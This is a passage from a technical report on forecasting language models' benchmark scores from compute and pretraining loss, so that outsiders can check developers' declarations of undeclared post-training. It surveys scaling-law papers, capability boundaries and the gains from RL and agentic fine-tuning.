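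Two models can predict the same text equally well but have different losses per token, because their tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, may split it differently. Suppose a model's losses on a passage add up to 300. If its tokenizer splits the passage into 150 tokens, the loss per token is 2.0. If the tokenizer makes longer tokens and produces only 120, the loss per token is 2.5. Comparing percentage changes doesn't solve the problem, because each dataset has its own irreducible loss and nobody outside the companies knows how close either curve is to that floor. For the same reasons, an outsider cannot compare the 1.92 from the worked example with either company's figures.

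### Why OpenAI's loss fell so fast

One explanation is that OpenAI had been stuck and then caught up. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post replying to METR, gw (2026) argues that the company failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, close to the date of METR's break, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of improvements, and then scaled up quickly because it already had far more computing power than its earlier models had used. gw infers a gap of five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, long enough for a very large training run, which outsiders usually estimate takes three to four months. gw calls this explanation the "null hypothesis to beat", without claiming that it is definitely what happened,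 and faults METR for leaving it out.

The figures are consistent with catching up. Between the releases of GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss fell by an average of about 0.057 a year, much slower than the rate since February. Some of the apparent acceleration could be progress that would have shown up in 2024 and 2025 if the earlier attempts had worked. Catching up would also explain why Anthropic, whose loss kept falling in those years, shows a milder change.

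AI systems may also have sped up the research itself. The best evidence for this concerns Anthropic. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, discusses an earlier METR assessment, which found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed while the growth of its training compute had not. METR guessed that AI was the main reason, though it thought other factors probably contributed in late 2025. The assessment measured progress by the company's capability index, not by loss, so it applies only loosely to OpenAI's curve. Still, a doubling is well below METR's four-to-ten range. Pachocki also expects the larger effect to come later. Lorica reports that he thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027. AI assistance may well have added to the drop in 2026, but it probably doesn't explain the break by itself.

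The break could also be partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has raised this concern about the shape of the graph, and that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts this explanation but doesn't rule it out. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for the change. If the newer tokenizer makes longer tokens, the change would have raised the loss per token in 2024 and hidden some real progress, making the first line look too flat. It could not have caused the drop after February 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again. Because the test uses company code, a developer that adds more similar code to its training data will also lower this loss faster than its loss on other text. If Anthropic's faster fall in 2026 is real, it is some evidence against a pure artefact, because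 it was measured on different data.

Catching up seems the best supported of these explanations, mainly because it accounts for both the flat years and the steep months. All of them could be partly true. The broad capability indices, which show no matching break, don't help distinguish between them.

None of these explanations involves hidden agentic training, and RL does not affect a model's pretraining loss in any case. OpenAI also published the figures itself. Yet an outside investigator who relied on the earlier trend would have found a gap of about 0.10 by November. If the investigator had used 0.028, the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, as the typical error s, the residual r would have been about 3.6. If errors followed a bell curve, a residual at least that large would occur in about one in 6,000 honest cases.

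Comparing OpenAI only with other developers' models from the same months would have been of limited help, because OpenAI's loss was falling about seven times as fast as before, while Anthropic's was falling only about twice as fast as before. A developer that has just solved an old problem will stand out from its contemporaries as well as from its own earlier trend. Before treating a larger-than-predicted gain as suspicious, an investigator would want to know whether the developer's earlier models were unusually weak for their compute.

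## Predicting benchmark scores from compute

An outsider can't tell from a predicted loss of 1.92 alone how many test questions the model in the running example should get right. Researchers predict scores from compute in two ways. Some predict the loss first and then convert it into a score, while others fit a curve of scores directly against compute.

### Through the loss or straight to the score

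The curve that converts loss into a score is usually S-shaped, because scores level off near guessing at one end and near the test's ceiling at the other. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the standard form:

score ≈ a × σ(b(L − l₀)) + c

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the sigmoid, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and L is the loss, either on general text or on the benchmark's own questions. The constant c is the score from guessing, a is the difference between c and the maximum score, and l₀ is the loss at the curve's midpoint. The constant b sets the steepness and is negative because a lower loss means a higher score. Researchers must fit these constants separately for each benchmark and kind of model.

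Small errors in the loss can become large errors in the score. Suppose a test has four options per question, so that c = 0.25 and a = 0.75, and suppose b = −10 (an invented value). For a model at the midpoint, a loss error of 0.025, which a factor of 2 in compute produces, changes the score by about 5 points. An error of 0.07, the gap between the two published sets of constants in the previous section, changes it by about 13 points. For a model scoring 96%, the same 0.07 error changes the score by only 2 to 4 points, depending on its direction.

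The direct method avoids this conversion. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, propose a law with only two constants:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of questions the model gets right and C is the training compute. Suppose a model trained with 10²² FLOP scores 40%, and α is 0.2 (again invented). Then −log Q is 0.92 at 10²² FLOP and falls to 0.36 at 10²⁴, a score of 69%. For multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues first subtract the score expected from guessing and rescale, so 40% on a four-option test counts as 20%.

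Krajewski and colleagues at Apple fitted the law to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict models with up to 6.7 times as much. The direct law missed by 1.5 points on average, while two versions of the two-step method missed by 4.4 and 4.7. They attribute the two-step method's larger errors to the second curve magnifying any mistake in the first. Their largest models used only about a twenty-fifth of the running example's compute, so the law would have to be extrapolated much further to be useful here.

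Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) got a more mixed result at ByteDance in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*. They used eight smaller models to predict the scores of a model with 70 billion parameters. Predicting the loss first, and then the scores from the loss, gave an average error of 5.3 points over eight benchmarks. The best simple method that predicted scores directly from compute had an error of 3.1 points, but two other direct methods did about as badly as the one that used the loss. Leaving out the loss therefore helps only if the curve that relates compute to scores has a suitable shape.

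The two-step method lets an investigator check the loss separately, but only if the developer releases the model as it was before post-training. Otherwise, an outsider has little reason to prefer this longer method.

### Why loss and score can part ways

A model's loss is an average over all the text in a sample, most of which has nothing to do with any particular test. Scoring rules also complicate prediction, because a score can rise sharply while the loss falls steadily. Suppose a correct answer is 20 tokens long and the model has to get every token right. If it gives each correct token a probability of 0.80, it produces the whole answer about 1% of the time. At 0.90 the figure is 12%, and at 0.95 it is 36%. Over the same range, the loss on those tokens falls from 0.22 to 0.11 to 0.05.

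Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. The usual scoring method counts the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.20 and the most likely wrong option 0.15, with the rest going to text that isn't an option. After more training, these probabilities rise to 0.30 and 0.35. The model's loss on the right answer has fallen, but it now gets the question wrong.

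The average loss also hides how losses vary across individual tokens. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to forecast test scores from a model's token-by-token predictions and its scores during the first 20% of training. Over 66 tasks, its average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for the standard S-shaped curve, even though Hu and colleagues gave the curve the true loss at every later stage, which a real forecaster would have had to predict. However, the network needs scores from partway through training, which an outsider with only the finished model doesn't have.

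Even the text used to measure loss can change which training data looks better. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. With the same models and the same scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, RedPajama looked better when they measured loss on web text, and C4 looked better when they measured it on computer code.

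Differences in training can separate loss from score as well. Xu and colleagues found that at the same training loss, smaller models sometimes outscored larger ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, models trained with a gradually falling learning rate did worse than models with a constant one at the same loss. (The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model.)

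These effects accumulate when the models come from different developers. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested 18 reasoning models from six families on six hard benchmarks. The rank correlation between a model's loss on web text and its scores was only 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. They then gave each model solutions written by stronger models and recorded how well it predicted each token. A combination of these measurements had a correlation of 0.81 with scores on held-out benchmarks.

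That is a large improvement, but I would not assume it carries over to checking a declaration. The measurements come from the released model, so undeclared training that raised its test scores would probably raise the measurements too. The prediction would then rise with the score, and the residual would shrink. To avoid this, an outsider would need to take the measurements before post-training.

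### Abrupt gains

Some abilities barely show in small models and then appear quickly as compute grows. A forecaster with only near-zero scores has almost nothing to extrapolate from. A different scoring rule sometimes reveals gradual progress, but Lourie and colleagues cite other cases in which the jump remains.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, measured the problem on Delphi, an open series of models that share one recipe and range from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. On GSM8K, every model below 10²² FLOP scored between 0.5% and 2%, while the largest scored 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP put the largest model's score 13 points too low. Adding models of up to 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the target, only reduced the error to 12 points. There was no hidden training in this case, yet the largest model would have looked 12 points too good for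 its compute.

The standard curve can also predict scores that are too high. Extrapolated from the two smallest models in the Qwen2.5 family, it predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would score close to 100% on AIME, a mathematics competition, but that model scored 12%.

van Adrichem and colleagues get around the lack of signal by giving the small models hints. They show a model part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words blanked out, or they let a stronger model influence its choice of each token. Scores rise smoothly as the hints get bigger, and a bigger hint has much the same effect as more compute. Apart from an adjustable floor and ceiling, their law is:

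score = σ(β₁z + β₂H + β₃)

where z is the logarithm of compute and H is the size of the hint. They fit the law to small models at many hint levels, then set H to zero to predict how a large model will do without help. For Delphi, this came within 3 points of the largest model's score using only models with a thousandth of its compute or less. Across all the model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

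The method still needs worked solutions and several smaller models from the same family. It is also more accurate with repeated training runs. The average error was 3.3 points with up to three runs at each Delphi size, but 10.2 points with only the original run. An outsider could try hints where a developer has released smaller versions of its model. But if those versions had the same undeclared training, the forecast would include its effects.

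### How often forecasts hold

Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped around, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising suddenly. Of ten tasks that two research groups had both used, three scaled differently in the two groups' results, although the groups had used some of the same training data. Scores on CommonsenseQA, for instance, followed a clean trend in one group's results and went up and down in the other's.

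The 39% figure is probably somewhat too low as a guide to forecasting in general. It includes only tasks that fit a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, and an S-shaped curve could describe some of the sudden rises, though only once they had begun. All 46 tasks also come from one study. The result still means that an outsider should check that a benchmark has scaled predictably before treating a surprising score on it as evidence.

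None of those tasks required a model to write out a solution. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied two that do, GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. They used Pythia, a family of eight open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and tried to predict the score of the model trained with the most compute from the scores of those trained with less. On GSM8K, forecasts from compute were useful only when the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. The error then settled at roughly 10% of −log(pass rate). For a true pass rate of 30%, that is an error of 3 or 4 percentage points.

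Schaeffer and colleagues also tried predicting benchmark scores from parameters and tokens separately, and from the probability each model assigned to reference solutions. The constants in the law based on this probability were stable over about five orders of magnitude of compute, but its forecasts for the largest model were no better overall.

For the running example, a hundredth of the compute is 10²² FLOP, or about 7,000 hours on an H100, which ten chips could finish in a month. A regulator could afford this, but it is a hundred times the compute of the largest run needed for the loss forecast in the previous section, and the outsider would still need to know the recipe.

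Forecasters have made more accurate predictions by treating questions differently according to their difficulty. Xu and colleagues grouped questions whose pass rates rose in similar ways as models grew. They set aside the groups with no usable trend, extrapolated each of the others, and used the results to estimate the score on the full test. This cut their average error for the 70-billion-parameter model to 1.6 points, with a maximum of 2.7.

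Patel and colleagues also used their token measurements from early checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3-7B to predict its scores after 18 times as much training. The typical error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute. The benchmarks were fairly easy multiple-choice tests, and all the checkpoints came from a single training run.

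### Why developers can predict their own models better

Nearly all the small errors in these studies come from forecasts in which the models share one training recipe. As with loss, a developer can hold the recipe fixed, and it can also test all its models the same way. An outsider who fits a curve across companies has to treat differences in data, architecture, tokenizer and testing as noise, along with errors in the compute figures.

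Data may matter most. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they share pretraining data, even if their size, architecture or tokenizer differs. The learning-rate results from Xu and colleagues suggest that this is only approximately true. But when the data changes, the relationship can fail completely. Krajewski and colleagues retrained their models on C4 alone and found that performance on code and mathematics fell to chance, while many general tests still followed the same kind of law.

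Hu and colleagues found that the standard curve's error was about four times as high on models with different data, sizes and architectures as on new runs of the recipes used to fit it. When Xu and colleagues applied question groups from ordinary models to a mixture-of-experts model, the average error rose from 1.6 to 3.1 points and the worst error rose to 8.1.

A developer also has years of experience in tuning its models, which an outsider would find hard to reproduce. The 2026 paper by Lourie and colleagues shows how much tuning matters for small models. They trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many combinations of training settings they tried at each size. With 4 or 16 combinations, they could not see a reliable scaling law for the loss. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. A regulator that trained a few small models with default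 settings could easily get a misleading curve, even with the right data.

Most of these forecasts are for models straight after pretraining. A developer's advantage may be smaller for the finished product, because post-training can change scores in ways that the developer's small pretraining runs didn't measure.

### Capability boundaries

An outsider who can't copy the recipe can instead check how well other developers' finished models score with the same pretraining compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues did this for thousands of open models (*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, 2026). They used about 5,000 sets of results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that closed in March 2025, and tested about 2,400 more models released up to March 2026.

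Each post-trained model's score was paired with the pretraining compute of its base model, excluding any post-training compute. So if a company fine-tuned somebody else's open model, the compute figure includes the original pretraining, which regulatory accounts may leave out.

Zhang and colleagues then estimated a capability boundary for each benchmark, which is the score that only 2% of models exceed at a given level of compute. They describe it with a sigmoid:

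q(z) = y₀ + L × σ(a + bz)

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute, so z = 24 for the running example. The floor is y₀, and L is the height of the rise above it (not the loss). The parameters a and b determine where the rise happens and how steep it is, and b can't be negative.

Zhang and colleagues used quantile regression to fit a curve to the upper edge of the scores, whereas an ordinary fit would run through the middle. Quantile regression penalises errors unequally. At the 0.98 quantile, a model one point above the curve adds 0.98 to the penalty and a model one point below it adds only 0.02. The total penalty is lowest when about 2% of the models are above the curve.

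Zhang and colleagues didn't use the best score at each level of compute, which tends to rise simply because more people have tried and is sensitive to outliers. One model built on Llama-3.2-1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next best models with the same base scored 36% and 8%. The researchers don't try to establish the cause, but they note that isolated spikes like this can come from overfitting to a benchmark or leaked questions.

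These are the boundaries at 10²⁴ FLOP, from a fit that pools models of different dates:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 82.8% |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional knowledge | 56.3% |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest competition problems in MATH | 53.9% |
| MUSR | Reasoning in several steps | 53.5% |
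| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% |

If the model in the running example scored 60% on GPQA, it would be almost 18 points above the boundary, and an outsider would have good reason to ask why. A score of 40% would be unremarkable, but it wouldn't rule out undeclared training. If a typical model with this compute scored 30% (an invented figure), undeclared training could add 12 points without taking the score past the boundary. The formula for r needs an estimate of the typical score for the declared recipe and of the spread around it, so the boundary can't serve as its "predicted" score.

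### Whether the boundaries last

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a boundary still holds for newer models by dividing the leaderboard into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025. They fitted the boundary on one period and checked it on the next, using only levels of compute that appeared in both. If the boundary holds, 98% of the later models should fall on or below it. The difference between the actual share and 98% is the coverage error.

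On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, the coverage error, which concerns the share of models rather than their scores, stayed within 2 percentage points. This is a good result, but an error of 2 points in the wrong direction means that 4% of models exceed the boundary instead of 2%, which doubles the number of honest developers who would come under suspicion. The later periods were only three months long, so the test provides little evidence about a boundary that is a year or two old.

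Using compute improved these forecasts less than one might expect. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the coverage error on later models was 2.2 points for the sigmoid and 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The fitting penalty, which also reflects how far models are from the curve, was about 21% lower for the sigmoid.

The newer models test the boundaries over a longer period. On most benchmarks, the boundaries from the leaderboard remained above the best scores of models released up to March 2026. The main exception was MATH Level 5, where the boundary kept rising, mostly for models trained with a lot of compute.

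Zhang and colleagues also estimated how far the boundary moved by fitting it to model size and release date instead of compute. For models with 13 billion parameters, the MATH Level 5 boundary rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. Some of this rise may reflect longer training, since the estimate holds size fixed but not compute. Even so, a model with 14 billion parameters and honestly declared training could plausibly score 90% in 2026, which is 36 points above the boundary in the table. On MMLU-Pro, the same estimate rose from 15% to 52%, close to the 56% in the table.

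Results for leading commercial models are similarly uneven. Among those for which Zhang and colleagues had compute figures, scores on a version of GPQA rose clearly with compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock AIME did not. Among the open models, three underlying factors accounted for about 95% of the variation across the six benchmarks, and only the largest factor rose clearly with compute. Compute may therefore predict general ability reasonably well but individual skills poorly. None of the six benchmarks measures long tasks with tools, so those tasks need separate forecasts.

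An outsider can keep the boundaries up to date fairly cheaply. Zhang and colleagues recovered nearly the same curves at about 20% of the testing cost by choosing models spread across the range of compute, and 5% was enough for GPQA and MUSR.

A bigger difficulty is that the boundaries are most stable on the benchmarks where post-training adds least to scores. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, post-training usually improved a base model's score only a little. It added the most on IFEval and MATH Level 5, the two benchmarks where later models exceeded the boundary more often than expected. Undeclared post-training would probably show up most clearly on benchmarks like these, but they are also where an old boundary is most likely to wrongly flag an honest developer.

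## How much known post-training methods add

The developer in the running example declared fine-tuning on example answers and RL on mathematics, so an outsider has to add the expected gain from both to any forecast for the base model. The best evidence of a method's gain is a test of one base model before and after applying only that method. Where no such test exists, the outsider can compare two finished models that differ mainly in the method, but the result includes the effects of every other difference between them.

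### Points and compute-equivalent gain

An outsider can state the gain from a post-training method in benchmark points or in pretraining compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, use the second measure. Their "compute-equivalent gain" is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to improve the score by the same amount. They wanted a common measure because different methods help on different tasks.

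Calculating it requires a curve that relates compute to the score. Under the direct law in the previous section, an invented model scored 40% at 10²² FLOP and 69% at 10²⁴. Suppose a post-training method adds six points at the lower budget. Then −log Q falls from 0.916 to 0.777, and with α = 0.2 the equivalent increase in compute is:

(0.916 / 0.777)^(1/0.2) ≈ 2.3

At the higher budget, the same six-point gain is equivalent to using 3.6 times as much compute, because the curve is flatter there and each additional point takes more compute. The compute equivalent of a given gain therefore depends on the budget.

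Davidson and colleagues reviewed published results on tool use, prompting, the software around a model, ways of choosing among several solutions, and the generation of training data. They ran no experiments of their own. Most of the methods improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

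These figures are dated because they come from before the first reasoning models, and some of the methods involve no training, but they still give a sense of scale. A fivefold gain would make the running example perform like a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well outside the factor-of-2 margin on a documented compute figure.

### Gains at constant loss

When a developer hasn't published its compute, pretraining loss can take its place. The clearest case is again the set of OpenAI models in Kaplan's article. Neither GPT-4o (loss 0.904, AECI 127) nor GPT-4.5 (0.876 and 137) is a reasoning model, so a line through the two gives a rough idea of what a better base model was worth without reasoning RL. For o3, with a loss of 0.902, the line predicts:

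127 + (0.904 − 0.902) × (137 − 127) / (0.904 − 0.876) ≈ 127.7

The actual score was 149, which leaves a residual of about 21 points. For o1, whose loss matched GPT-4o's, the residual is 15.5. To gain another 21 points from pretraining alone, loss would have had to fall by about another 0.06, if the line held that far. At the pace Cotra and Denain measured for OpenAI before 2026, this would have taken nearly three years.

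A straight line through two points fits both exactly, so it gives no estimate of how far an ordinary model typically falls from the line. The prediction for o3 also depends almost entirely on GPT-4o, because o3's loss is only 7% of the way from GPT-4o's to GPT-4.5's. If GPT-4o happened to score five points too low for its loss, the true gain would be about 17 points, not 21.

Noise in the tests is a smaller problem. On the public version of the index, Epoch AI gives o3 a score of 147.1, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5. Some of the 21 points come from the long chains of thought that o3 produces before answering. RL taught the model to use them, but they take more computing power every time it runs.

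Anthropic's models gained less at constant loss. If Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet share a base model, which their equal losses suggest but don't prove, then post-training added 10.5 points in eight months and brought the score to 140.5. The 2.9-point gain from 3.5 to 3.6 is close to what noise could produce. If each score is uncertain by about 1.6 points, as o3's is on the public index, the difference between two scores is uncertain by about 2.3 points.

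Comparisons between models from the same company are more reliable than comparisons between Anthropic's models and OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones.

Anthropic's newer models make it possible to estimate the missing error bar, at least for one developer. 机器之心 reports scores for seven models from 2026 whose losses are also public:

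| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A least-squares line through these models rises by 5.6 points for each 0.01 fall in loss, and the models typically fall about 1.9 points from it. With so few models, a 95% prediction interval for another model in the middle of the range would extend about five points either way. For somebody inside Anthropic predicting the next Claude, with similar methods and the same tests, a gap of 21 points would be far outside that interval. An outsider comparing companies would predict much less accurately.

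The slope also mixes the effects of lower loss and newer post-training, because the models with lower losses mostly had newer post-training too. Extended back to a loss of 0.279, the line predicts a score of about 155 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 15 points above its actual score. Either post-training improved a lot between early 2025 and mid-2026, or the relationship between loss and score isn't linear over that range.

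Separating the two effects takes models with a wider mix of dates and losses. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a LessWrong post from November 2026, used 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text written after the models' training data ended, corrected for differences in tokenizers, and fitted a law of this form:

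ECI = constant − b × loss + g × years

The yearly gain at a fixed loss, g, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open reasoning models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress did not come from lower loss. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text, code or a miscellaneous collection.

An outsider can use g to update an old comparison. If the reference models are a year older than the model under test, they should add about seven points to the prediction before calling anything an excess. The interval of 4.8 to 9.0 is for the average trend, and individual models vary more. Ivanov's law has an R² of 0.90, so its typical error is about a third of the spread of scores among the 19 models.

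Seven points is probably too high for a tool-only developer, because many open reasoning models from this period had agentic training, and the trend includes whatever that training added to their general scores.

Calendar dates can also mislead because companies adopt the same method at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures, driven by reasoning models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist argued in late 2026 that this was two separate events. By this account, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, while Anthropic's showed no visible change until it roughly doubled in late 2025.

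nostalgebraist asks why the second break shouldn't simply be large-scale reasoning RL reaching Anthropic a year later. Others attribute it to coding agents that speed up AI research. The data are sparse, and both could have contributed. If nostalgebraist is right, an honest developer that adopts reasoning RL late will gain a lot in a few months while its competitors do not. A declaration should therefore include the date when the developer first used each method at scale.

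### How well early RL results predict later ones

"RL on mathematics" could mean a week of training or several months. To predict what a given amount adds, researchers fit curves of test scores against RL compute, much as they do for pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study such curves and settled on this form:

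R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the share of problems the model solves after C units of RL compute, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises.

Suppose a model starts at 30% and has a ceiling of 61%, with B = 2 and C_mid = 2,000 GPU-hours. All of these values except the ceiling are invented. The model reaches 45.5% after 2,000 hours, 59.2% after 8,000 and 60.5% after 16,000, so the last 8,000 hours add only about 1.3 points.

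Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 held-out problems. For their longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict the score over the next 50,000. The predicted ceiling was 64.5%, and the score levelled off near 65%. A power law fitted to the same data, the usual choice for pretraining, implied that the model would eventually solve every problem.

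They repeated a shorter run three times and found that the fitted ceiling varied by about 1.5 points either way. They suggest an error margin of 2 points.

These predictions are accurate, but they don't extrapolate far. The longest run only doubled the compute used for the fit, and a run on a larger mixture-of-experts model nearly tripled it. By comparison, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that fitted curves predict performance later in training more reliably for some mixes of training problems and some test subjects than for others.

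Results differ between RL recipes by more than the error in the fit. In one comparison by Khatri and colleagues, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, although the same change made little difference to this model in their final recipe, ScaleRL. Larger batches and longer chains of thought also raised the ceiling but slowed progress at first, so a method that looks worse in a short run can do better in a long one. Some recipes became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours.

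A declaration that mentions only "RL on mathematics" reveals none of these choices. An outsider also can't fit the curve, because only the developer has the checkpoints that the early scores come from. If the developer handed over those scores, a regulator could check whether the final result was on the curve.

The shape of the curve is useful even without them. Once a model is near its ceiling, running the same RL for longer adds very little, so a developer that ran twice as much RL on mathematics as it declared would usually gain only a point or two on similar problems. RL on a new kind of task starts a new curve, with most of its gain still to come. OpenAI's models fit this pattern loosely. The first large dose of reasoning RL added 15.5 points on the index in o1, and o3 added only about 6 more at nearly the same loss, although Khatri and colleagues say RL compute grew more than tenfold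 between the two. However, the index doesn't test models on their training problems, and OpenAI may have changed other things too.

Khatri and colleagues also put DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL run at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute, while Epoch AI had estimated about 20%. The lower figure is probably better because it relies on DeepSeek's own account.

Their experiments cover mathematics and some programming problems that the model answers in a single response. They leave agentic RL to future work. An agentic attempt can fail because of a broken test environment or one bad early command, so there is no strong reason to expect agentic RL to produce curves as smooth as these.

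### What agentic training has added

The most useful evidence on agentic training comes from research groups that published their recipes with scores from before and after training. Many of them used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model has to explore the code and edit it so that it passes tests the model hasn't seen.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, fine-tuned a model on records of successful attempts by stronger models. The other three groups used RL: Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*; Luo, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSWE*; and Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SkyRL-Agent*.

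| Recipe | Starting model | Agentic training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning on 491 successful attempts | 7.0% | 20.6% |
| Golubev and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Fine-tuning on the model's own successes, then RL | 11% | 39% |
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | RL on about 4,500 tasks, using 64 H100s for six days | about 23% | 42.2% |
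| Cao and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | RL on software tasks | 24.4% | 39.4% |

The gains range from 14 to 28 points, which is large for the compute involved. The run by Luo and colleagues took about 9,200 chip-hours, or at most about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP at the utilisation assumed for the running example. Alibaba pretrained Qwen3-32B on about 36 trillion tokens, or about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND formula. The RL run therefore nearly doubled the score on software tasks with about 0.2% as much compute as pretraining. An undeclared stage of this size would be smaller than the error in any compute estimate, but a 19-point gain on SWE-bench Verified would be easy to measure.

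The last two rows come closest to a repeated experiment. Two groups started from the same model, used only RL, and gained about 19 and 15 points. An outsider who knew the base model and general method would still have had to allow for a difference of at least four points between recipes.

Some of these gains come from teaching the model to follow instructions and format its commands correctly, which is not new ability in the usual sense. Golubev and colleagues began with a round of fine-tuning for this purpose, which alone raised the score from 11% to 20%. A model that understands the bug gets no credit if its commands are badly formed. The "before" scores would probably have been higher, and the gains smaller, if the software had been better suited to the untrained models.

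Published gains are also larger than typical ones, because groups whose training failed are less likely to write it up. A model that already solves most of the benchmark cannot gain another 19 points, so the table is a guide for models of about this strength, not for the leading commercial models of 2026.

Claude 3.6 Sonnet shows the same pattern in a commercial model. Anthropic released it in October 2024 as an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reported that its score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 33.4% to 49.0%, with particular gains in agentic coding and tool use. Anthropic ran these tests itself, with its own software around the model. But the model's loss was unchanged, and its AECI score rose by only 2.9 points, so an investigator who looked only at the general index would have seen almost none of the improvement on software tasks.

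### Whether a gain carries over to another base model

These figures help an outsider only if a method adds about as much to one model as to another. Cheng and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model of similar size, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems with the same RL method. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many tasks outside mathematics one improved and the other got worse.

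The effects of fine-tuning were just as uneven. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 40,000 mathematics solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Gemma got worse on every kind of task outside mathematics, while the smaller Qwen improved on some knowledge and planning tasks. Cheng and colleagues think the solutions suited Qwen better because they came from the same model family. An outsider who used one model family's gain to predict another's could get even the sign wrong.

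Cheng and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that a base model can already approach a problem in several ways, and RL makes the ways that earned rewards more likely. The model then improves on other tasks where those approaches also work, and gets worse on tasks that need an approach RL has made rarer. The result therefore depends on which approaches the base model tends to use, as well as on the training problems.

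To look for this effect, researchers had the Qwen model answer 240 questions 16 times each, before and after RL. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the answers after RL used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the 16 answers to the same question before RL. RL may not have created these strategies, since 16 answers could easily miss a rare one.

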